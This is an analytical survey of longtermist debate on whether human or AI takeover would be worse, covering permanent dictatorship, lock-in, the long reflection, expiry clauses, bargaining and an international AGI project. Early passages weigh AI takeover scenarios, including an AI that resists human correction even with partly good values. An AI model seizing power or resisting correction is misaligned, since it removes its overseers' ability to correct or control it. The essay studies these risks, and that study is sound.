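Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI system. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. Developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour, and they can monitor a system in training far more closely than a society can monitor its members. He thought that the AI models of early 2025 were already more patient, honest and selfless than most people.

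A system's good behaviour in conversation is limited evidence about what it would do if it controlled the world. Davidson also expects later models to learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, where the reward is for getting things done. A system trained like that might care about clear plans, tidy code and steady progress, and waste much of the future on well-organised projects that benefit nobody. He still expects some training in helpfulness and honesty to lead it to create a good deal of value.

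But most people would never try to take over the world, so the average isn't the right comparison. Davidson suspects that people who would try are more likely to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy. An AI takeover would likewise be evidence that something had gone badly wrong in training.

This selection could favor bad values more strongly among AI systems than among humans, because AI values are harder to predict. Suppose we score values so that humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that AI systems are better on average, at 1, but have a standard deviation of 3. If every human and AI system scoring below −2 would seize power given the chance, the humans who did so would average −2.4 and the AI systems −3.6.

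Davidson thinks a cut-off like this is misleading, since whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for laws and other people's freedom than on what they would do with the future. Someone with admirable aims and no such respect might take over in order to achieve them. If values are only partly responsible for the decision, takeover is weaker evidence of bad values:

| How much takeover reveals about values | Average human who takes over | Average AI that takes over |
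|---|---|---|
| The full effect, as in the cut-off example | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| Half the effect | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |

The effect may be weaker for AI than for humans. Developers try to teach AI systems good values and also to accept correction from humans, and Davidson thinks an AI could resist correction even if it had partly learned good values. If takeover has the full effect for humans and half the effect for AI, human takeover scores −2.4 and AI takeover scores −1.3, so human takeover is worse. The ranking therefore depends on how strongly a takeover selects for bad people and on how much a failure to keep AI under control would reveal about its other goals, and nobody has measured either.

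Humans may also be more likely than AI to do the very worst things. An AI with strange goals might fill the galaxy with something worthless, but it would have little reason to be sadistic or take revenge. If one dictator in a hundred would create a future ten times as bad as the best future is good, that possibility alone would lower the expected value of human takeover by 10% of the best future's value. Davidson adds that any AI able to take over would have to be clever enough to avoid disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats. A human ruler could avoid the same mistakes by following AI advice, so this point applies only to rulers who wouldn't listen.

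Some critics expect AI to care about things that have no value to anyone else. Davidson doubts this, since AI systems seem to use many of the same concepts as people. He admits that learning more could change an AI's values beyond recognition, but it could also do this to a human ruler's values. Human values have changed before; a thousand years ago, for example, people might have said that only God was good.

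In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent extreme suffering, had often discussed the question. The commenter said that various LessWrong users had also considered it and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation, but reported this opinion without offering a new argument for it. The commenter also complained that readers were taking "might be worse" to mean "would be worse on average".

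### Stable totalitarianism and the character of rulers

The worst form of human takeover would be stable totalitarianism, a totalitarian regime that never ends. Bryan Caplan discusses this danger in *The Totalitarian Threat*. His explanation of why the Soviet Union and communist China changed emphasises new leaders and the example of richer, freer countries. This gives some reason for concern about AI, because a world government whose AI systems kept enforcing its founder's wishes after his death would have no new leaders with different ideas and no foreign countries to envy.

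80,000 Hours gives two reasons to expect such a regime to be cruel. People willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and even a well-meaning ruler would have no incentive to keep serving people who could never remove him. Between 1975 and 1979, the Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power, murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians. If a regime like that lasted forever and most lives under it were worse than not existing, it would be worse than extinction.

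Future dictators may also be less cruel than past ones. Many dictators torture dissidents and censor newspapers because they are afraid of losing power, and a ruler whose position was perfectly safe would have no such motive. He might also be rich enough to give everyone a better life than today's billionaires have, at almost no cost to himself. Or he might have taken power reluctantly, to stop a race to build unsafe AI. 80,000 Hours doesn't find these arguments especially compelling but thinks they are plausible enough to consider. Davidson similarly suggests that some people are ruthless only to get ahead, and might behave better once they had nothing left to gain. None of this would stop a fanatic or someone who enjoyed revenge from being cruel.

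Even a kind ruler might preserve the mistakes of his time. If the Romans or the Victorians had made their moral views permanent, the result would have been terrible, and they would mostly not have known it. Someone in power is more likely to question their values when power is dispersed. Suppose a single ruler has a 5% chance of seriously doing so. If a hundred people held power and each had the same chance, the chance that at least one of them would is over 99%, and that person might persuade others. A ruler who wanted to find out what was right could arrange for far more reflection than would otherwise happen, though 80,000 Hours warns that this reflection would draw on a narrow range of experience.

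A dictator might also give up power. One with a 1% chance of doing so each year would almost certainly resign within a thousand years. But suppose half of all possible dictators are like this and the other half would never resign. After a thousand years, about half of the dictatorships would still exist, practically all of them under rulers who would never resign. People who fought hard to seize power seem more likely to be in the group that never resigns, and a ruler could join it deliberately by ordering his AI systems to ignore any later decision to step down.

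### Whether the remedies conflict

A policy that makes one risk smaller can make another larger. Three proposals would have roughly these effects:

| Policy | AI takeover | Weapons of mass destruction in private hands | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central AGI project | Probably less likely, if it reduces haste | Less likely | More likely |
| Wide release of advanced models | Could go either way | More likely without good safeguards | Less likely |
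| Strong surveillance against weapons | Little direct effect | Less likely | More likely to last |

**A central AGI project** would have no competitors to beat, so it could take more time over safety. It could also keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. But whoever ran it would control the most powerful technology in the world. Suppose the project cuts the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 6% but raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3% to 8%. Because it adds five percentage points of one risk and removes four of the other, it is worthwhile only if a dictatorship would be less than 80% as bad as an AI takeover. On these numbers, someone who agreed with Davidson's tentative ranking would have to reject the project.

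That calculation assumes that centralising AI ends the race. A national project would still have foreign rivals, who might hurry or take greater risks to avoid living under the winner. A joint international project would avoid some of this, but only if its members trusted one another to share control.

**Wide release** makes it harder for a few people to have far better AI than everyone else. It also lets hospitals, banks and governments use AI to defend themselves. But one of the millions of new users may want to build a bioweapon. According to 80,000 Hours, sharing capabilities needn't increase this risk if developers can make the models safe enough. That is easier when a company runs the model and can block requests than when anyone can download and alter it. The effect on the risk of AI takeover is uncertain because more people could study and check powerful systems, but more could also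 deploy them carelessly.

**Surveillance** is most attractive if future technology lets small groups kill millions of people. But a state that can find every secret laboratory can probably find every secret meeting too. If a government watches eight billion people to find a thousand would-be bioterrorists, and its system wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand, officials will have to investigate eight million innocent people. Monitoring sales of dangerous equipment would reveal much less about people's political views, but it would miss anyone who didn't need to buy any.

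Surveillance might not create a dictatorship by itself, but it would help one survive. The world-government example, where a 1% risk of extinction was less bad than permanent authoritarian control, involves the same trade-off. The case for surveillance is stronger if the risk of extinction is higher, or if people could reliably end the programme once better defences existed.

Other policies reduce several risks at once. Audits of AI systems can reveal tampering whether a human or another AI was responsible, and better security at AI companies makes tampering harder. Davidson suggests training AI software engineers in simulated companies, where they would sometimes receive feedback on how they treated colleagues and customers. He thinks this could make the AIs less likely to take over, and kinder if they did.

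80,000 Hours argues that regulation, international agreements and progress in alignment could reduce the other risks without a benevolent dictator, so the world doesn't have to choose between having one and disaster. It isn't sure whether power concentration would increase or reduce those risks overall. It also warns that campaigns against power concentration could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas, or by convincing leaders that they must seize power before someone else does. It therefore prefers work that would be hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency rules, to detailed descriptions of how a coup might succeed.

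### The 2025 debate week

In March 2025, the EA Forum held a debate week on whether extra effort should go to reducing the chance of "our" extinction or to improving the futures in which "we" survive. Users marked their position on a scale from disagreement to agreement and could explain it in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025). The organisers' closing post, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image but gives no overall figure in its text.

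Several commenters who favoured preventing extinction thought that improving the future mattered as much or more, but that nobody knew how to do it. Others replied that the future might be bad even if humanity survived, for example if people treated digital minds as they now treat farm animals. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued that almost everyone has a reason to prevent extinction, while few people are planning for a world with AGI.

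In the symposium that week, MacAskill made a similar argument with numbers. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, so cutting each American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person, or over $3 trillion for the whole country. He didn't expect anyone to spend that much, but he thought funding for preventing extinction would grow as the dangers became clearer, while interest in the quality of the far future would not. Tremlett objected that officials designed the $10 million figure for much smaller decisions.

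The vote is poor evidence about power concentration because voters interpreted "our extinction" differently. A footnote defined "our" as intelligent life from Earth, so it wouldn't count as extinction if AI killed every human and carried on without them. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt followed the footnote and counted nearly all work on AI risk as work on better futures. Another user thought he had voted the wrong way by mistake. William Kiely said he had ignored the footnote because it changed the ordinary meaning of the question. Two people with identical views about AI could therefore have voted on opposite sides.

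Estimates of extinction risk are hard to compare for the same reason. MacAskill put the chance of passing the point of no return for all intelligent life from Earth this century at about 1–5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause in AI development, put the chance that misaligned AI will wipe out the biosphere this century at about 90% if there is no pause. He counted this as extinction because he thought the AI systems left behind probably wouldn't count as life or matter morally. The two estimates are for different events, so we can't tell from them how far the two men disagree about the danger from AI.

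The voters chose to take part in a debate on a forum for effective altruists, so they don't represent experts or the public. A Forum user, jackva, thought the exercise had little practical use because few projects clearly serve one aim and not the other. That is a fair criticism of the question as a guide to policy, since a good audit of an AI system might prevent an AI takeover, a coup or both. Protecting people from AI takeover and protecting them from dictators both counted as working towards better futures, so the vote couldn't show whether voters feared AI takeover or dictators more.

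The grantmaker Tyler John suggested a question that would have separated them: whether to focus on making sure that humans have final control over AI or that they do good things with it. He also described attempts to change the world's trajectory as long-term power grabs by people with a particular set of values, a view he called cynical and oversimplified but roughly his own. If he is right, a campaign to save the future from a dictator's values could differ from the dictator's project mainly in whose values it would make permanent.

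## Which lasting arrangements would be acceptable, and who may choose them

People who want to prevent a permanent tyranny face a dilemma. Suppose they set up a world agency to stop anyone from building a private army of AI soldiers. If later voters can close the agency, a would-be dictator has to win only one vote before he can build his army and perhaps rule forever. If nobody can close it, the world has a permanent authority strong enough to defeat any army, which is close to what its founders feared.

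The same difficulty applies to Karnofsky's suggestion that people might need lasting measures to keep the future open. Every arrangement faces it to some degree, but some lock in much less than others.

### Outcomes, procedures and bans

A lasting arrangement can fix an outcome, such as one official religion for the whole world. It can instead fix only a procedure, such as majority voting, and let later generations decide everything else. Or it can fix only a ban, for example on weapons that could kill billions of people.

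MacAskill observes in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that every generation has been confident it knew what a perfect society looked like, and that its descendants found its mistakes obvious. One way to test an arrangement is to ask what would have happened to people's basic rights if an earlier generation had adopted it. For example, if a world convention in 1750 could have made its decisions permanent, and most of the delegates saw nothing wrong with slavery, it might have made slavery permanent.

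If the delegates had fixed an **outcome**, by making the social order of 1750 permanent, slavery would never have ended.

A fixed **procedure** would have been safer, but how much safer depends on who could vote. Take a country with 100 adults, of whom 30 are enslaved, 35 are free women and 35 are free men. If everyone can vote, the enslaved people need 21 allies for a majority to abolish slavery. If only free men can vote, abolition needs 18 of the 35, and many of them profit from slavery. Delegates who accepted slavery would probably have let only free men vote. Even letting everyone vote wouldn't protect a small minority, because 5 enslaved people would need 46 allies among the other 95.

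People today might make a similar mistake about digital minds. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, since they could multiply much faster than people. Giving them equal votes would soon let them outvote everyone else, but without votes they might remain people's property forever, as software is now. He says he doesn't know what a good society with both kinds of beings would look like, so a permanent voting rule adopted today would settle a question that nobody can yet answer.

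One compromise would be a rule that lets voters extend the vote to new groups but never take it away. Abolitionists could have used such a rule to extend the vote. But a party could also create a million digital supporters, give them all votes and stay in power for good.

A permanent **ban** on certain weapons would have left slavery in place in 1750, but later generations could still have abolished it. Bans usually leave later generations more choices than the other two arrangements. But they can still contain their writers' errors, since the same delegates might have banned slave revolts. A permanent ban on slavery would have protected people whatever the majority thought, but this convention would have voted it down. Every ban also needs an enforcer, who might use the same power for other purposes.

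### The long reflection

Toby Ord's answer to this problem is to wait. He describes three phases in passages from *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes at length in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). People first bring existential risk down to a low level and keep it there, which Ord calls existential security. They then work out what they really want, during the long reflection. They set about achieving humanity's potential only after that.

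During the reflection, people would hold back from any bold step that could settle much of the future, such as redesigning human biology, until they were confident enough about their broad aims. Supporters of the reflection have suggested it might last anywhere from a few centuries to a million years. Ord compares the first two phases to designing a constitution for humanity. He would prefer the fewest binding international rules that could stop one or two countries from ruining everyone's future. He doesn't want to turn the world into one country, because that could lead to global totalitarianism or make bad values permanent.

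Hanson doubts that so few rules would be enough. Most irreversible change comes from many small choices with similar effects, which within a few decades can add up to something extremely hard to undo. No single person decided that most people should live in cities, for example. Preventing changes like that for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks any body that could do it could fairly be called a "world government".

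He also worries that the reflection might never end. People would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision. If 50 states must all agree to end it, and each has an independent 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 50 agree is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A second vote wouldn't help if the same few states always refused. A simple majority rule would make the reflection easy to end, but it would let 26 states start sending out settlers while the other 24 still objected.

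Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, similarly doubts that people who could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project would ever want to stop. He also expects that only authoritarian institutions could make people give up so many short-term gains. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress might damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress, which would defeat the purpose of the reflection.

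One reply, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, argues that the dispute is really about values, because Hanson doesn't share the aim of making the future good by present human standards. That may explain why the long reflection doesn't appeal to him, but it doesn't answer his practical arguments. A supporter who thinks human values are precious still has to explain how to stop gradual change without a world government, and how to end the reflection once it has begun.

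A better reply is to propose a much shorter delay. Hanson accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to think longer about especially important decisions. A 30-year delay in settling other star systems would fit that description, unlike a million-year delay for philosophy.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, find a problem with the order of the phases. People are supposed to reach existential security before they decide what humanity's potential is, but an existential risk is by definition a threat to that potential, so they can't know they are safe until they know what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction, but they expect much more disagreement beyond that. For instance, someone who hopes to overcome the limits of the human body would see slower technological progress as a danger,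 while someone without that hope would see it as a safety measure.

### Viatopia

MacAskill, who used to promote the long reflection with Ord, now treats it as one version of a broader idea, which he describes in *Viatopia*. Viatopia is his word for a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He compares people today to lost adventurers who may not know where they should end up but can climb to higher ground and look around.

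MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, which has gone badly. Others solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill likes much about this second approach, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For example, it gives people no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser first.

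MacAskill describes what viatopia would contain by adapting the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", things such as health and freedom of thought that rational people want whatever else they want. A society would similarly benefit from wealth, scientific knowledge, low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid wars, whatever its members were aiming for. MacAskill adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging debates so that better arguments tend to win. He calls the list provisional.

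Viatopia avoids some of Hanson's objections because it doesn't require society to stand still. It still faces the dilemma, since one item on the list is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the structures. The items can also conflict. A society that keeps as many futures open as possible has to tolerate groups that want to close them off, and if it suppresses those groups instead, somebody has to decide which groups to suppress.

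### Expiry dates

The simplest protection against a permanent mistake is to make new institutions temporary. Under a reauthorisation clause, a law ends after a set period unless people vote to renew it. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation".

*How to Make the Future Better* gives the example of Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were temporary.

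MacAskill suggests that a clause could also run for a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. If AI systems thought 50 times as fast as people, they would do 1,000 years' worth of thinking in 20 calendar years, and a law that was sensible at the start might be badly out of date long before it expired.

Jefferson's proposed rule that laws expire after 19 years would have done little for the people he enslaved. They had no vote, so free men could have renewed slavery every 19 years. An expiry date gives voters a chance to correct a mistake, but they have to be willing to take it.

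Expiry dates also weaken good laws. Suppose a ban on civilisation-ending weapons must be renewed every 20 years and has a 98% chance of passing each vote. After 1,000 years and 50 votes, the chance that it has never lapsed is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. That would be acceptable for a tax, which a later parliament could bring back, but not for this ban, because a single lapse could be catastrophic. Expiry dates are most useful when a law is likely to be a mistake and a lapse would do little harm.

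Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) identifies another problem with treaties that expire. If one country has become much stronger by the renewal date, it can demand better terms. Both sides can foresee this, so they may race to be the stronger one when the talks begin, and the original treaty may collapse before it expires.

### Limits on claiming space

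Delay is especially attractive for space because almost nobody would have to give anything up yet. MacAskill wants countries to restrict claims on space resources until they have agreed how to share them. The limits could apply only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Alternatively, a clause in a new law could ban travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, except for verified scientific missions. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now because few officials expect it to matter.

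He expects that without limits, countries or companies will grab what they can and keep it, which he calls "seizers keepers". It is still unclear which private uses of space would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and the United States takes a permissive view. A shorter post on LessWrong, *How to make the future better*, proposes building an international understanding that the treaty clearly prohibits such grabs.

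*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that superintelligent AI might help people write better space treaties than they could today, so a treaty now might do harm. This is a good argument against dividing up the galaxy now, but a much weaker one against a temporary ban on claims, which would leave the division to people with better advice. Enforcement is a harder problem for the ban, because if settled star systems are easy to defend, one launch during a short lapse could create a claim that nobody could reverse.

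### Sharing power and bargaining early

Another approach is to ensure that many groups still have power when the important decisions are made. MacAskill suggests that armies buy AI from several companies, and that several branches of government oversee its use. Democracies outside the United States could build more data centres and expand their part of the chip industry. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already run parts of the chip supply chain that would be slow to replace, which gives them bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion.

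Groups that share power don't have to agree about morality. In what MacAskill calls a "grand bargain", they would divide the universe's resources among different value systems. Forethought argues that some bargains like this are possible only while nobody knows who will win. In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an equal chance of becoming dominant. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so its utility is the logarithm of its resources. A 50% chance of 10,000 and a 50% chance of 1 is then worth as much to it as a guaranteed

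10,000^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 100 units

An equal split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

The deal gets harder as one side pulls ahead. With a 95% chance of winning, the leader would want at least 10,000^0.95, or about 6,300 units, while the weaker side would settle for as little as 1.6. The leader would therefore reject an equal split and could demand almost everything.

This example supports the objection that keeping options open favours those who are already strong. If everyone waits until they understand the future better, they will also know by then who has won, and the winner will have little reason to share. People who call for patience may therefore be unintentionally helping the likely winner.

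But an early deal favours whoever is strong enough to take part in negotiating it. If the United States and China split everything between them, nearly four fifths of the world's people would live in countries that got nothing.

Individuals could bargain too. Suppose Ava wants resources mainly if there are objective moral facts, and Ben values them equally either way. They could agree that Ben pays Ava if a trusted AI concludes after long reflection that such facts exist, and that Ava pays Ben if it concludes that they don't. Ava would have more resources in the case where she values them most, and Ben could benefit if the odds were in his favour. They would first have to agree on which AI to ask and how to phrase the question.

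People might sign away far too much in deals like these. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests letting people commit only, say, 10% of their future resources, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when they were made. The cap would also limit how much a good deal could achieve.

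### An international AGI project

MacAskill sets out a more detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), an unfinished note that he expects to be wrong in many specifics. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree to stop training the most advanced models outside the project, so that the project could slow down at dangerous moments without losing a race.

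The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. To stop the United States from taking over, leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

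These rules restrain the United States, but they also give it a veto over everything. Only about a tenth of the world's people live in the nine countries. MacAskill concedes that the membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but he thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries any real say. He tentatively prefers the plan to a US-only project, regulated private companies, and a project run by the United Nations.

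The draft treaty is an interim arrangement that its members would have to replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill himself thinks AI could bring a century of progress in under ten years, so five years might be far too long. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* warns that the board of the first successful project would control its AI systems by default, and might gain enough of an advantage through them to dominate the world. By the time the interim terms expired, people outside the board might be unable to insist on new ones.

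The plan can also illustrate MacAskill and Assadi's "grand challenges" test, which sets a threshold of 0.1% of the future's expected value. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of going ahead, its voting rules then have a 20% chance of shaping the world permanently, and good rules would make the future 10% better than bad ones. Choosing good rules is then worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.2%, and passes the test. If the chance of going ahead is only 2%, the figure falls to 0.04% and the choice fails. The test can direct attention towards large decisions, but its result depends on who supplies the estimates.

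### The cost of delay and the case for stopping

A delay of centuries would lose very little of a future lasting billions of years, but most of the harm would fall on people alive today. If advanced AI could cure most diseases, a century's delay would mean that nearly everyone now living died without the cures.

Delay is also risky if a catastrophe could happen in the meantime. Suppose a period of reflection lasts 10,000 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe each year. The chance that civilisation survives it is about 90%. If people could otherwise have made themselves completely safe at once, the reflection would be worthwhile only if it made the future more than a tenth better for a civilisation that survived.

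Someone who finds all these plans alarming might conclude that AI development should stop until people have settled who will control it and for what purpose. Cremer and Kemp ask why researchers who blame new technology for most of the risk so rarely consider stopping it. The usual alternative is to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. That requires predicting years in advance which inventions will be dangerous, and adjusting the speed of many connected fields at once. Cremer and Kemp see no reason to think this would be easier than a simple ban.

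During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 international convention prohibited the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. AI is harder to restrict because companies and armies expect to gain much more from it than anyone gained from weather modification.

MacAskill also wants to slow the intelligence explosion, but he doubts that governments could easily enforce limits on software. A country that secretly broke an agreement might get far ahead before anyone noticed. But he thinks American and Chinese leaders would both dislike an economy that doubled every six months, since they might lose power as a result. They could start with limits that are easier to check, such as caps on how many chips or power stations each country builds in a year.

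A complete stop would prevent a rushed lock-in for as long as it held. Somebody would still have to inspect the world's data centres, and somebody would have to decide when the questions were settled. If that decision required a global consensus, the stop could last forever, for the same reasons as Hanson's long reflection.

### The objection from legitimacy

No proposal so far settles who has the right to carry it out. The philosophers, donors and AI researchers who warn that a small group might impose its values on the whole future are themselves a small group planning to influence it. Tyler John raises the same worry when he describes trajectory changes as long-term power grabs.

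Cremer and Kemp develop it into an argument about the study of existential risk. They think a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism (which aims for the greatest total wellbeing) and transhumanism (which values exploring ways of life beyond present human limits).

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold these views. In a survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and total utilitarians would be a small part of that group. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view could still be true, but they argue that relying on one unusual view is risky when nobody knows which moral view is right.

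What counts as a disaster depends on one's values. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes both a nuclear war that killed everyone and a billion years in which people lived sustainably and as equals but never made major technological progress. Many people would see the second future as a success, so a policy to prevent it would go against their wishes.

The group also has influence. Cremer and Kemp report that its ideas have reached the UN Secretary-General and a British prime minister, and that much of its money comes from billionaires. By their count in December 2021, Open Philanthropy, which two billionaires founded, had made $196 million in grants related to risks from AI. Following the political theorist Hélène Landemore, they define an elite as a group with decision-making power whose members would be unlikely to be picked in a random draw from the population.

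Finally, enormous stakes can seem to justify extreme measures. Cremer and Kemp's example is Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which discusses worldwide surveillance as a defence against catastrophic technologies. An authoritarian state could take over such a system. Some readers regard the paper as a thought experiment, but Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom published it in a policy journal and promoted it in a TED talk.

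One reply is that publishing arguments is very different from seizing power. MacAskill notes that abolitionists and campaigners for women's votes also spent decades building influence before they could change society. They were minorities too, and few people now think they should have waited for a majority to begin. This is a good defence of writing books and campaigning, but it doesn't cover drafting the rules of a project that could dominate the world, or advising the few officials who would run it. The abolitionists were also trying to give power to people who had none, and their opponents could keep arguing with them afterwards.

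Viatopia's supporters could instead reply that they want to keep options open and have no particular future to impose. Cremer and Kemp are sceptical of neutral language like this. People who promise to preserve humanity's options usually mean the options they consider valuable, since they would be glad to rule out a dystopia. Critics can at least see the values behind an openly transhumanist plan.

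Longtermists can also answer that no living majority represents everyone affected. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate there will be 10¹⁴ future people, so even a vote of all 8 billion people alive would include fewer than one in 10,000 of those affected. Voters may also be wrong about what is acceptable, and a vote in 1750 might well have endorsed slavery. This weakens the claim that democracy would make a permanent decision legitimate, but it doesn't justify letting a small group decide instead, since that group would be even less representative. It is mainly a reason for everyone to avoid making more permanent than necessary.

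The last reply is that somebody will decide anyway. If careful people do nothing, a company or a general may claim other star systems first. That could easily be true, but the general could use the same argument to justify acting before the philosophers do.

MacAskill warns people against concluding that they should have more power because they are the most responsible, since they may not act as nobly as they expect. He recommends that they instead help others gain influence, make their arguments in public and build systems that distribute power.

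MacAskill also gives an argument in favour of concentrating power. Suppose the future is worthless unless people get five separate decisions right. If five independent groups each have a 60% chance of getting theirs right, the chance that all five do is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A single ruler who is equally likely to get everything right or everything wrong has a 50% chance of success, even though he is worse at each decision. MacAskill balances this against his warnings about seeking power. But an ambitious person could accept the calculation and ignore the warnings, and nobody would know in advance whether he would get the decisions right.

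Cremer and Kemp want a more diverse field and democratic control over its policies. They also want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are best, so that people with different values can work together on the first. This separation would help with asteroids and pandemics but much less with lock-in, because nobody can call a lasting arrangement good or bad without saying which futures are better. A citizens' assembly could debate that, but somebody would have to choose its members, decide whether digital minds could join, and persuade the governments and companies that control AI to obey it.
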